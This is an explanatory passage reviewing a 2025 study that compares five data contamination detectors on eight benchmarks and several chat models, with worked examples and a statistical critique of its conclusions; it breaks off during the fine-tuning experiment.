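# Samuel, Zhou and Zou on the unreliability of data contamination detectors for large language models

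## What is benchmark contamination, and how do the five detectors look for it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school maths problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the web, so the questions and often the answers can end up in the training data. Data contamination is the presence of benchmark items, exact or altered, in a model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer can repeat it without working it out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same kind.

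How much contamination changes a score depends on how often the test set appeared in the training data. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, cite earlier work in which a test set that appeared only once barely changed the score. It also matters which part of the dataset, or split, leaked. Benchmark makers often publish a training split, which anyone may train on, and a test split meant only for measurement. Contamination with the test split is the serious kind.

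Anyone who holds a model's training data can search it for a benchmark's questions, but outsiders usually can't. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on the subject and checked ten leading models from a public leaderboard in October 2024. None of the models' developers had identified the training data or given access to it. Outsiders must instead use a detector, a method that estimates from a model's behaviour or probabilities whether a given text or dataset was part of its training data.

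### The study and its terms

In *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2025) compared five detectors on eight benchmarks and four chat models. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois Chicago, posted the study in September 2024 and published it in the proceedings of COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025. They asked whether the leading models of the time showed signs of contamination with hard benchmarks, whether the detectors could identify contamination that enters late in training and in altered form, and whether the detectors agreed with one another. They had some reason to doubt the detectors, whose inventors had mostly tested them on older datasets, such as film reviews and news items, and often on early models.

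Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train it further on questions paired with good answers, which turns it into an assistant. A benchmark can enter the training data at either stage. During fine-tuning, developers may first replace the benchmark's short answers with worked-out solutions (answer augmentation), so that the model never trains on the items in their published form.

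Detectors also differ in the access they need. Black-box access means seeing only a model's text output, while grey-box access adds token probabilities. Two statistics recur below. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random seen item above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no contamination. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.05 as significant.

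### Min-K% Prob

A text that is new to a model will usually contain a few words to which the model gives a very low probability. In a text from the training data such outliers should be rarer. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, built Min-K% Prob on this hypothesis. It works with log-probabilities, i.e. the logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token in view of the tokens before it. A log-probability is never above zero, and closer to zero means more expected. The detector keeps the k% of tokens with the lowest values and averages them:

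Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the kept tokens xᵢ

E is the number of tokens kept. Shi and colleagues tried values of k between 10 and 50 and settled on 20, so in a text of ten tokens only two are kept. The table gives made-up log-probabilities for such a text under a model that has not seen it and one that has.

| | The | committee | met | in | Ghent | and | elected | a | new | chair |
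|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen | −2.1 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −0.9 | −7.2 | −1.0 | −3.1 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Seen | −1.9 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.6 | −2.6 | −0.7 | −2.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.1 |

In both rows, "committee" and "Ghent" have the lowest values. The score is (−4.0 − 7.2) / 2 = −5.6 for the unseen text and (−3.0 − 2.6) / 2 = −2.8 for the seen one, so a cut-off of −4, for example, would separate them. The average over all ten tokens differs much less, from −2.4 to −1.5, because words like "a" and "in" are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen the text.

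Shi and colleagues tested their method on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia pages about events that they assembled so that the correct answers would be known. It holds 394 pages from 2023 onwards, which the tested models could not have seen, and 394 from before 2017, which they very probably had seen. Their method's AUC averaged 0.72 across five open models, compared with 0.67 for the best older method, which uses the plain average. Detection was easier with larger models and longer texts.

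They also planted benchmark questions by continuing to pretrain a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 27 million tokens, including 200 questions from each of four datasets. The AUC for telling these questions from held-back ones averaged 0.86. The plain average reached 0.84, so selecting outliers added little. The result also depended on the training settings. With a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times lower, the AUC on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

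Samuel and colleagues rightly doubt the ground truth of WikiMIA, which is based only on dates. Pages about the events of 2023 contain names and topics that older text lacks, so a model may give them low probabilities because they are new, and the detector then measures age instead of membership in the training data. Fu and colleagues report that two other groups found that scores of this type performed close to chance when the seen and unseen texts came from the same corpus. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that unseen text made up of common words tends to be misclassified as training data. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a newer detector, still uses WikiMIA as one of its two test collections.

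Samuel and colleagues also object that the code was not available and that Shi and colleagues give no threshold above which a text counts as seen. The second objection is not entirely fair, because Shi and colleagues did set a threshold when they looked for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. They chose the cut-off that best separated excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised from excerpts from 50 books first published in 2023. But this method requires labelled examples for the model being tested, and outsiders will rarely have these for a benchmark.

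Samuel and colleagues therefore report only the mean and standard deviation for each split, with k = 20. They print the means as positive numbers, although log-probabilities cannot be positive. They presumably dropped the minus sign, so a smaller number in their tables would mean a more familiar text.

### The canonical order test

Oren and colleagues test a whole dataset instead of a single text. Benchmarks are published as files with the questions in a particular order. The test assumes that the dataset is exchangeable, meaning that no order of its questions is more probable than any other. A model that was not trained on the file should then give the published order no higher probability, on average, than a shuffled one. If a model does give the published order a higher probability, the file was probably in its training data.

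To run the test, one cuts the file into consecutive blocks, or shards, joins the questions of each shard into one text and records its log-probability. One then shuffles the questions within the shard a number of times (each shuffle is a permutation), averages the log-probabilities of the shuffled texts and takes the difference:

s = log p(published order) − mean of log p(shuffled orders)

If a shard has a log-probability of −2,310 in the published order and −2,322 on average after shuffling, s is +12. One such difference could be chance, so a t-test over all shards checks whether the mean difference is further above zero than chance would explain, and gives the p-value. A simpler version ranks the published order among shuffles of the entire file, but with 100 shuffles its p-value cannot fall below about 0.01. Unlike heuristic detectors, both versions let the tester set the false-alarm rate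 in advance if the dataset is exchangeable, though the sharded version guarantees that rate only approximately.

In 2023 Oren and colleagues validated the test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each. They included each set between 1 and 100 times. Using 50 shards and 51 permutations, the test detected all seven sets that occurred at least ten times, with p-values below one in a billion, but missed all three that occurred once. In a further experiment, they found that the limit of reliable detection was around four copies.

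The test's weak point is its assumption of exchangeability, as its inventors concede. Numbered questions or duplicates within a file are enough to violate this assumption, and the inventors suspected that this was true of at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. The test also detects only verbatim copying in the published order, so a developer who shuffles or rewrites the questions before training removes the signal.

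This test and Min-K% Prob need only log-probabilities from the model, which is grey-box access, though the papers describe it differently. Oren and colleagues speak of "black box" models, and Samuel and colleagues write that both methods require the model's parameters.

Samuel and colleagues note that the test requires a lot of computation, since every shuffle of every shard needs another pass through the model, and long questions add to the computation in each pass. The burden is moderate for small models: Oren and colleagues tested 65 files in under 24 hours with a 7-billion-parameter model. Samuel and colleagues were working with models ten times that size, so they cut the test down to 100 questions, 10 shards and 25 permutations. The numbers of shards and permutations are within the range that Oren and colleagues had found to work well, but 100 questions is far fewer than the 1,000 they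 had used to tune these settings. A non-significant result from the smaller version is therefore weaker evidence that a model is clean.

### Token completion overlap

Commercial models often don't provide usable probabilities, so a detector has to work from their text output. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) drew ten random items from a benchmark split and had the model complete them. One prompt gave the first part of the item, its label if it had one, and the names of the dataset and split, and told the model to complete the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. A second prompt asked for a completion without naming the dataset. One item starts with a dog that chases a cat up a tree. GPT-4 produced the dataset's own next sentence, "The cat waited at the top", when the prompt named the dataset, and a longer paraphrase when it didn't.

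The method can reach a verdict in two ways. The first compares the completions with the originals by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, or BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, and flags the split if completions from the prompt with the name score significantly higher than those from the prompt without it. The second has GPT-4 grade only the completions from the prompt with the name, and flags the split if at least one of the ten is an exact match or at least two are near-exact matches. Samuel and colleagues describe their threshold as one exact match "and" two near matches. Read literally, that rule is stricter than the original, but it may just be loose wording, since they say they used the method unchanged.

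Golchin and Surdeanu tested the detector on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 14 splits from seven datasets and compared its verdicts with those of two human experts. The match rule agreed with the experts in 14 of 14 cases for GPT-4 and 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. ROUGE-L agreed with them in 13 of 14 cases for GPT-4 but only 7 of 14 for GPT-3.5, which is no better than chance. These results are less impressive than they sound because the experts did not know what was in the training data. They looked for matches among the completions and applied the same rule of one exact or two near-exact matches. Their agreement with GPT-4 therefore shows that GPT-4 can grade matches the way people do, but not that the method detects contamination.

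In a smaller but more relevant experiment, the inventors trained GPT-3.5 further on parts of three datasets that had looked clean. Afterwards, the model reproduced at least one item from each dataset word for word.

The detector assumes that a model that has seen an item can recite it. Fu and colleagues doubt this because several studies in their review show that verbatim recall takes repeated exposure and is stronger in larger models. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the item. Samuel and colleagues add that "near match" is ambiguous, which could let GPT-4's bias as a judge affect the result, and that nobody knows how where an item is cut affects ROUGE-L and the p-value.

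### The word perturbation quiz

Recitation also had a practical problem, because the November 2023 version of GPT-4 often declined, on copyright grounds, to complete dataset items that the June 2023 version had completed. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, avoided this by having the model pick the original item from a list, so it outputs only one letter. GPT-4 first rewrites each item several times, replacing words with synonyms but keeping the meaning and sentence structure. The model under test then has to pick the option with the exact wording of the dataset. The version published in 2025 in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* has five options: the original, three rewritten versions and "none of the provided options".

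Language models favour certain answer letters regardless of content, and much of the method corrects for this. A preliminary quiz contains only rewritten versions and shows which letters the model picks less often than chance. The real quiz puts the original in each of those positions in turn, and the highest result counts as the maximum level of contamination. For the training split of AG News, a set of news items, GPT-4 never picked B, C or D in the preliminary quiz of 100 questions. When the original was at B, C or D, it picked that letter 88, 80 and 75 times respectively, which gives a maximum of 88%. An early version with four options also corrected for lucky guesses by estimating contamination as (observed share − 0.25) / 0.75.

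This is perhaps the most informative of the original validations, because it tested the quiz against known amounts of contamination. Golchin and Surdeanu took two datasets newer than the models' training data, MeetingBank (meeting summaries) and AuTexTification (detection of machine-written text), and further trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each. They then ran the quiz on samples of 100 items of which the model had seen all, half or none. The table shows the maximum contamination level the quiz reported, in per cent.

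| Model and dataset | All seen | Half seen | None seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MeetingBank | 87 | 49 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5, AuTexTification | 70 | 48 | 5 |
| Llama 2, MeetingBank | 85 | 48 | 2 |
| Llama 2, AuTexTification | 74 | 47 | 2 |

The completion method found at most 1% in any of these cases, but the models had read the items as plain text in three passes, to imitate pretraining. The method's inventors state that this was not instruction fine-tuning, and they claim to measure only verbatim contamination.

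A comparison with OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 is harder to interpret. OpenAI had reported contamination of about 25% for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and about 21% for DROP, a reading test. The quiz gave estimates of roughly 56% and 43%. Golchin and Surdeanu conclude that their method detects more contamination. OpenAI's search was crude, since it matched short strings of characters, but the gap could also arise if the quiz overestimated contamination.

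Samuel and colleagues suspect that this method overestimates contamination. Text with swapped synonyms tends to read less naturally, and the original instructions for rewriting did not protect names and numbers, so a capable model might pick out the original because it sounds right. The right-hand column of the table gives some evidence against this, since the models there hardly ever chose unseen originals over rewritten versions. It is an open question whether the same holds for stronger models, or for maths problems and code. In their own version, Samuel and colleagues had Llama 3 do the rewriting and forbade changes to names and numbers. They put the original in a random position and do not mention the correction for favoured letters, so their figures are raw accuracies, not estimates of the share of items seen.

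### The local order quiz

Samuel and colleagues' own detector adapts the idea of the canonical order test to black-box models. It takes a random item from a dataset, gives the model a description of the dataset and the name of the split, and asks which of four other items comes directly after it in the original file. Random guessing would be correct about 25% of the time. The description comes from the dataset's GitHub or Hugging Face page, if one exists, on the assumption that a web crawl that collected the data would also have collected that page. For MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, all options come from the same category so that the subject matter does not reveal the answer.

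The method assumes that some local order survives pretraining, even though developers feed the text to the model in random batches. Samuel and colleagues admit that this is demanding, because the model must have seen the items in sequence and be able to reproduce that sequence on request. A heavily contaminated model can therefore still score low. A model can also score high without having seen the items if the file is sorted by label or topic, because the next item will resemble the current one and the model can match on that resemblance.

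Samuel and colleagues had not tested their own detector on a model with known training data before the comparison began, unlike the inventors of the other four. They asked each model 100 questions per split. With that many questions, guessing would score between about 17% and 33% in 95 out of 100 runs, so a score of 30% is not evidence of contamination.

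## What did the detectors say about GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and did they agree?

Samuel and colleagues chose six challenging benchmarks that developers were using to present new models, and two traditional ones from earlier research on contamination. The six are GSM8K, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, DROP, HumanEval and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that two simple algorithms had answered wrongly. The two traditional benchmarks are AG News and IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Five of the eight appear with both a training and a test split, so each model has 13 rows of results.

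The main results cover GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), Claude 3 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. It is unclear which Claude 3 model was tested, because the description of the study and the caption of the results table name Sonnet, the mid-sized model, but the discussion of the results names Haiku, the smallest. The researchers tested a fourth model, Llama 2, only on the six challenging benchmarks and mainly used it as the starting point for the model they contaminated on purpose.

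The researchers ran most detectors on 100 items per split, but they used only ten for token completion overlap and ran a reduced version of the canonical order test. Min-K% Prob and the order test need token probabilities, which were available only for the Llama models. The table shows 15 of the 39 rows. The two quiz columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the completion column gives exact matches, near matches and the p-value for ROUGE-L.

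| Model | Split | Word quiz | Order quiz | Completion | Min-K% | Order test (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ARC-Challenge train | 67 | 29 | 1 / 0 / 0.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | ARC-Challenge test | 76 | 28 | 0 / 0 / 0.03 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | DROP test | 57 | 21 | 0 / 0 / 0.99 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval test | 83 | 36 | 0 / 0 / 0.21 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K train | 72 | 36 | 0 / 1 / 0.21 | – | – |
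| GPT-4 | GSM8K test | 74 | 22 | 0 / 0 / 0.65 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | IMDB test | 76 | 83 | 0 / 0 / 0.01 | – | – |
| Claude 3 | MMLU test | 29 | 21 | 0 / 0 / 1.00 | – | – |
| Claude 3 | HumanEval test | 90 | 24 | 0 / 0 / 0.06 | – | – |
| Claude 3 | GSM8K test | 91 | 16 | 0 / 0 / 0.53 | – | – |
| Claude 3 | IMDB test | 60 | 65 | 0 / 0 / 0.36 | – | – |
| Llama 3 | BIG-Bench Hard | 48 | 20 | 0 / 0 / 0.38 | 10.14 | 0.11 |
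| Llama 3 | HumanEval test | 85 | 31 | 0 / 0 / 0.40 | 7.42 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 | AG News test | 69 | 33 | 0 / 0 / 0.60 | 11.58 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | IMDB test | 41 | 86 | 0 / 0 / 0.01 | 9.13 | 0.21 |

In the word quiz, the model has to pick an item's original wording, and guessing would score 20 to 25%. Almost every score is far higher, which at face value means that nearly every split leaked into every model. Samuel and colleagues see this as a sign that the quiz overestimates contamination, as they had suspected. HumanEval, where the models scored 83, 90 and 85%, may be an example. The researchers rewrote only its docstrings, the plain-language descriptions inside the code. A docstring with swapped synonyms may no longer match the names in the surrounding code, so a model could pick out the original without having seen it before. But HumanEval is also public and widely copied, and real contamination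 of all three models would produce the same scores.

The sharpest conflict between two detectors is in Claude 3's results for the GSM8K test split. Claude picked the original wording 91 times out of 100, but the next item in the file only 16 times, slightly less often than guessing would. It may have seen the problems in a different order, or been unable to recall the order. It may also never have seen them, and picked the original wording because the synonyms in the other options were awkward. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

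The completion method produced three p-values below 0.05 in 39 rows, and chance alone would produce about two. Samuel and colleagues apply this threshold loosely. They take p-values of 0.06 (Claude 3 on HumanEval) and 0.10 (GPT-4 on BIG-Bench Hard) as signs of contamination, but don't mention the 0.03 for GPT-4 on the ARC-Challenge test split. They also write that exact and near matches revealed no contamination in the newer benchmarks, although GPT-4 completed one item of the ARC-Challenge training split exactly, which is enough to flag the split under the original rule. The match rule therefore flags only the training split and the p-value flags only the test split, so the two criteria disagree on both.

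The order test's lowest p-value for Llama 3 was 0.11, which is not significant. Samuel and colleagues nevertheless see possible contamination with BIG-Bench Hard, citing this p-value and the Min-K% figure of 10.14. The Min-K% figure is evidence of contamination only if higher figures mean more familiar text, and the reverse is probably true. The Min-K% figures seem to depend mostly on the kind of text. They range from 6.5 for DROP to 11.6 for AG News, but the training and test splits of the same benchmark differ by at most 0.4.

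### The film reviews

Order quiz scores were highest for IMDB. GPT-4 picked the correct next review 81% of the time on the training split and 83% on the test split. Llama 3 scored 77% and 86%, and Claude 3 scored 65% on both. Samuel and colleagues write that their quiz and the completion method both provide significant evidence of IMDB contamination for all three models. This is wrong for the completion method on Claude 3, where the p-values were 0.08 and 0.36.

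The quiz scores have a simpler explanation, because neighbouring reviews in the file usually concern the same film. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, the training split opens with several reviews of *I Am Curious (Yellow)*, and later has more than a dozen reviews in a row of *The Zombie Chronicles*. Hugging Face's documentation for the dataset, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, gives a limit of 30 reviews per film and a size of 25,000 reviews per split. Samuel and colleagues drew the wrong options at random, so the right answer will often be the only option about the same film as the target review, and a model can find it by reading the reviews. This method would fail mainly where the next review is about a different film or where it is unclear which film a review is about, which is consistent with scores well above chance but below 100%.

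The researchers guarded against such clues for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Doing the same for IMDB would mean taking all options from reviews of the same film. Until someone does that, the IMDB scores are not evidence of contamination. Of the other 33 order quiz scores, only four are above the range that guessing would usually produce, and all four are GPT-4's.

### What OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4

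OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives contamination estimates that can be compared with the detectors' results. The estimates are 25% for HumanEval and about 21% for DROP, but much lower for ARC (3.4%), GSM8K (1%) and MMLU (0.6%). Samuel and colleagues note that none of their methods detected the contamination of DROP, and that only the order quiz partially detected that of HumanEval, with a score of 36%. They evidently disregard the word quiz, since its scores were high for everything.

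A detector's failure to flag DROP counts against it less than it seems to. OpenAI searched the pretraining data for three random 50-character strings from each item's question or context, but not its answer. DROP's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may only mean that the data included the article, not DROP's questions. The completion method would also have had few leaked items to find. If a quarter of a benchmark has leaked, a sample of ten items contains two or three leaked ones on average, and the model still has to reproduce one almost word for word.

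OpenAI disclosed that it had deliberately mixed part of the GSM8K training split into GPT-4's training data, and that its search found almost none of the test split there. Samuel and colleagues don't discuss this. A working detector should therefore give a stronger signal for the training split. The word quiz did not, with 72% for the training split and 74% for the test split. This supports the suspicion that the quiz's high scores have little to do with exposure, although OpenAI held back some of the training items and didn't say how many. The order quiz gave 36% and 22%, a difference in the right direction that would be significant on its own (p about 0.03). But the study allows 15 such comparisons between training and test splits, so one difference of this size could easily be chance.

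### Do the detectors contradict one another?

To measure agreement, Samuel and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between the results of each pair of detectors. Spearman's method replaces values by their ranks and checks whether the two rankings match. A result of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite rankings, and 0 means no relation. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

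where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. As an example, one can compare OpenAI's estimates with GPT-4's word quiz scores on the same five benchmarks.

| Test set | OpenAI's estimate (rank) | Word quiz (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6% (1) | 68% (2) | 1 |
| GSM8K | 1% (2) | 74% (3) | 1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.4% (3) | 76% (4) | 1 |
| DROP | 21% (4) | 57% (1) | 9 |
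| HumanEval | 25% (5) | 83% (5) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. With only five benchmarks, two unrelated rankings would correlate at 0.4 or higher about a quarter of the time, so this correlation is not evidence that the quiz works.

Samuel and colleagues pooled the results of all their models, including the deliberately contaminated one. Their tables contain 57 rows for the three methods that need only text output, but 31 for any pair that involves Min-K% Prob or the order test. The last column below gives the sign expected if both detectors tracked contamination. Accuracies should rise with contamination and p-values should fall. The Min-K% figures should also fall if the researchers dropped the minus sign.

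| Pair | Rows | Correlation | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word quiz, Min-K% | 31 | 0.320 | − |
| Completion, Min-K% | 31 | −0.198 | + |
| Order quiz, order test | 31 | −0.187 | − |
| Completion, order test | 31 | 0.096 | + |
| Word quiz, order test | 31 | 0.076 | − |
| Completion, word quiz | 57 | −0.067 | − |
| Order quiz, Min-K% | 31 | −0.063 | − |
| Min-K%, order test | 31 | 0.040 | + |
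| Word quiz, order quiz | 57 | −0.014 | + |
| Completion, order quiz | 57 | −0.009 | − |

Six of the ten signs are as expected, about as many as coin flips would give. Samuel and colleagues infer from the lack of strong correlations that the methods "cannot all be simultaneously correct", but this doesn't follow, for several reasons.

Two good detectors correlate only if contamination varies enough for them to detect the differences. Suppose each detector measures the true percentage plus an independent error. The expected correlation (Pearson; rank correlation behaves similarly) is then V / (V + E), where V is the variance of true contamination across the rows and E is the variance of each detector's error. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how much V can differ between recent base models (models before post-training). On the six challenging benchmarks of Samuel and colleagues,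 the share of leaked test items runs from 0 to 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and from 2 to 96% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash, with a standard deviation of about 40. If each detector's errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation would be 9/109, or 0.08, in the first case and 1,600/1,700, or 0.94, in the second. Nobody outside the companies knows which case GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 resembled.

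The sample is also small. None of the ten correlations is significant, which would require a value beyond about ±0.36 with 31 rows or about ±0.26 with 57. The true thresholds are higher, because the same splits recur with each model and the rows are therefore not independent. Most of the pairs could still be moderately correlated, but these data don't support the researchers' suggestion that the order quiz could substitute for the order test with closed models. That suggestion is based on the correlation of −0.187, and Llama 3's results for IMDB count against it, with 77% and 86% in the quiz but unremarkable p-values of 0.60 and 0.21 in the test.

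Even the largest correlation, 0.320, probably comes from differences between the models rather than from contamination. Llama 3 had higher word quiz scores than the original Llama 2 on the nine splits they share (56% against 42% on average) and also larger Min-K% figures (8.2 against 7.3). Pooling models that differ in this way creates a positive correlation even if neither detector responds to contamination.

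Samuel and colleagues concede that they took a "slight statistical liberty" in ranking p-values alongside other scores, but the problem is more than slight. If a split is clean, a well-behaved test gives a p-value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A split with a p-value of 0.9 is therefore no cleaner than one with 0.5, but it is ranked as cleaner. In a table where most p-values are well above 0.05, most of the ranking is noise.

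Finally, the detectors measure different things. A developer who shuffled a benchmark before training on it would leave a trace that the word quiz could detect but the order test could not, and both results would be correct. The results contradict each other only if one reads a negative result as proof that a split is clean, and none of these methods can prove that.

Research on image models shows that even valid detectors can disagree widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, studied methods that determine whether an item was in a model's training data. They set three such methods to a false-alarm rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and the training images each method detected barely overlapped. Even a single method, built three times with different random seeds, detected largely different images each time. Combining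 methods raised the AUC by 36% over the best single one, so the weaker methods contributed real information. But Wang and colleagues knew which images the models had trained on. Nobody outside the companies knows what GPT-4 and Claude 3 were trained on, and combining detectors that don't work would only add noise.

Given these correlations, someone who runs one of the detectors can't assume that another would give the same result. Testing whether any of them is right requires experiments with known training data.

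### Testing the assumptions directly

In a review published in the *Findings* of the NAACL conference in April 2025, Fu and colleagues sorted the detection methods in 50 papers by what each must assume about models, and identified eight assumptions. For example, methods that prompt a model with a dataset's name assume that training preserved the link between the name and the items. This assumption fails if the items appeared in the training data without the name.

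They tested three assumptions that have no special requirements: that models give higher probabilities to texts they have seen (the basis of Min-K% Prob), that they memorise the wording of those texts (the basis of the word quiz), and that they are more certain of the next token in them. To test these on pretraining data, they used Pythia and OLMo-2, two open model families with published training data. For each of nine subsets of the data, they took up to 1,000 items from the training split and the same number from a held-out split of the same source, so that seen and unseen texts would be alike.

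On pretraining data, the methods performed close to guessing. Averaged over all methods, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.52 across subsets for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 0.49 to 0.53 for OLMo-2. Variants of Min-K% Prob did no better than 0.54 on the weakest and strongest subsets. Pythia models of other sizes, from 70 million parameters upwards, showed the same pattern. Fu and colleagues suspect that in pretraining a model learns what a kind of text looks like and rarely memorises single items. However, Pythia went through its training data only about one and a half times, while a popular benchmark may appear on the web in many copies, so these results do not rule out detecting one.

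Fu and colleagues then took the seen and unseen texts from different sources and found that the results depended on the sources. For Pythia, YouTube subtitles from the training data had an average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model) of 13.2, while unseen scientific papers had 8.0. A detector that relies on perplexity would tend to classify the unseen papers as training data and the seen subtitles as new text. If the sources were swapped, the same detector would look excellent. This problem, known as distribution shift, also affects the Min-K% figures for Llama 3, where a difference between DROP and AG News may only mean that news items are harder to predict than DROP's passages.

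Counting earlier work, Fu and colleagues conclude that six of the eight assumptions can fail under certain conditions. The other two have such specific requirements that they are hard to test.

Results were more varied for fine-tuning data. Perplexity separated seen from unseen items almost perfectly on one medical dataset, with an AUC of 0.994, but its AUC was only 0.59 on another from the same fine-tuning run.

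## Did the detectors notice benchmark questions planted in training?

Samuel and colleagues contaminated a model themselves to check the detectors against known training data. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on parts of the six challenging benchmarks, and ran all five detectors before and after fine-tuning. They call the contaminated model an oracle because they know which benchmark data they fine-tuned it on and can judge the detectors against that.

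The experiment imitates instruction fine-tuning with answer augmentation, using step-by-step solutions that Llama 2 itself wrote. The researchers packed four items into each training example and kept the order of the original file so that detectors that rely on order could work. They fine-tuned all of the model's parameters for three epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶. The data included all of MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, half of the training splits of ARC-Challenge and DROP, and a quarter of HumanEval and of the GSM8K training split. It included nothing from the test splits of ARC-Challenge, DROP and GSM8K, so these serve as controls.

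These percentages describe only the fine-tuning. Meta has not published Llama 2's pretraining data, so the model may already have been trained on some of the items. The experiment can therefore show whether a detector responds to added exposure, but not whether its result before fine-tuning was correct.

### Why fine-tuning might leave fewer traces

Samuel and colleagues expected this contamination to be harder to detect than contamination in pretraining, for two reasons. First, fine-tuning usually goes through the data one to three times, whereas pretraining, they write, often repeats the same passage because developers cut the text into overlapping windows. Second, answer augmentation changes the items.

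The argument from repetition is doubtful. Shi and colleagues assume the opposite, that models train on each text only once in pretraining but usually several times in fine-tuning. They also argue, based on earlier theoretical work, that detection gets easier with more repetition, a higher learning rate and a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, so on this view fine-tuning should often make detection easier.

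The argument from changed answers is better, at least for benchmarks with long answers. In GSM8K the published answer is a worked solution, so a generated solution replaces much of the item, whereas nearly all of an MMLU item stays the same because its answer is a single letter. But even an unchanged question leaves a strong trace only if training adjusts the model to predict it. Developers often calculate the training error on the answers alone, and Samuel and colleagues don't say whether they did.

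### The quizzes, the completions and the order test

The table gives results for four of the detectors before and after fine-tuning. It lists only near matches for the completion method, because that method found no exact matches at either point.

| Split | Planted | Word quiz (%) | Order quiz (%) | Near matches | Completion (p) | Order test (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test | 100% | 29 → 33 | 26 → 24 | 0 → 0 | 0.090 → 0.477 | 0.99 → 0.81 |
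| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 33 → 38 | 23 → 21 | 0 → 0 | 0.053 → 0.833 | 0.00 → 0.10 |
| ARC-Challenge train | 50% | 27 → 29 | 27 → 22 | 0 → 0 | 0.034 → 0.211 | 0.15 → 0.33 |
| DROP train | 50% | 29 → 29 | 23 → 31 | 0 → 0 | 0.697 → 0.767 | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| HumanEval test | 25% | 75 → 76 | 28 → 14 | 4 → 0 | 0.039 → 0.021 | 0.07 → 0.36 |
| GSM8K train | 25% | 60 → 37 | 27 → 22 | 1 → 0 | 0.229 → 0.473 | 0.61 → 0.28 |
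| ARC-Challenge test | 0% | 25 → 31 | 21 → 36 | 0 → 0 | 0.154 → 0.035 | 0.80 → 0.57 |
| DROP test | 0% | 38 → 33 | 31 → 24 | 0 → 0 | 0.453 → 0.646 | 0.16 → 0.30 |
| GSM8K test | 0% | 62 → 57 | 21 → 30 | 0 → 0 | 0.311 → 0.093 | 0.41 → 0.07 |

Samuel and colleagues set two requirements for a good detector. Its results should track the percentage of questions planted, and they should not change on a clean test split merely because the model trained on the matching training split. In the first six rows, quiz scores and matches should therefore rise and p-values should fall as the percentage increases, while the last three rows should stay about the same.

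The word quiz score changed by six points or less on eight of the nine splits, which is within chance for 100 questions. On the GSM8K training split, it fell from 60% to 37% after the model had trained on a quarter of the split. A change this large is very unlikely to be chance (p about 0.001), and training on the questions should have raised the score. The score on the GSM8K test split fell by only five points, but it should have fallen equally if the cause was the fine-tuned model solving the maths problems when it should have picked an option.

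Conditions favoured the order quiz on the two fully planted benchmarks, because in a pack of four consecutive items, three have their successor in the same training example. The model still scored 24% on MMLU and 21% on BIG-Bench Hard, no better than guessing. Its highest score after fine-tuning was 36%, up from 21%, on the ARC-Challenge test split, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Samuel and colleagues had interpreted the same score as partial detection when GPT-4 reached it on HumanEval. The rise on ARC-Challenge considerably weakens that interpretation.

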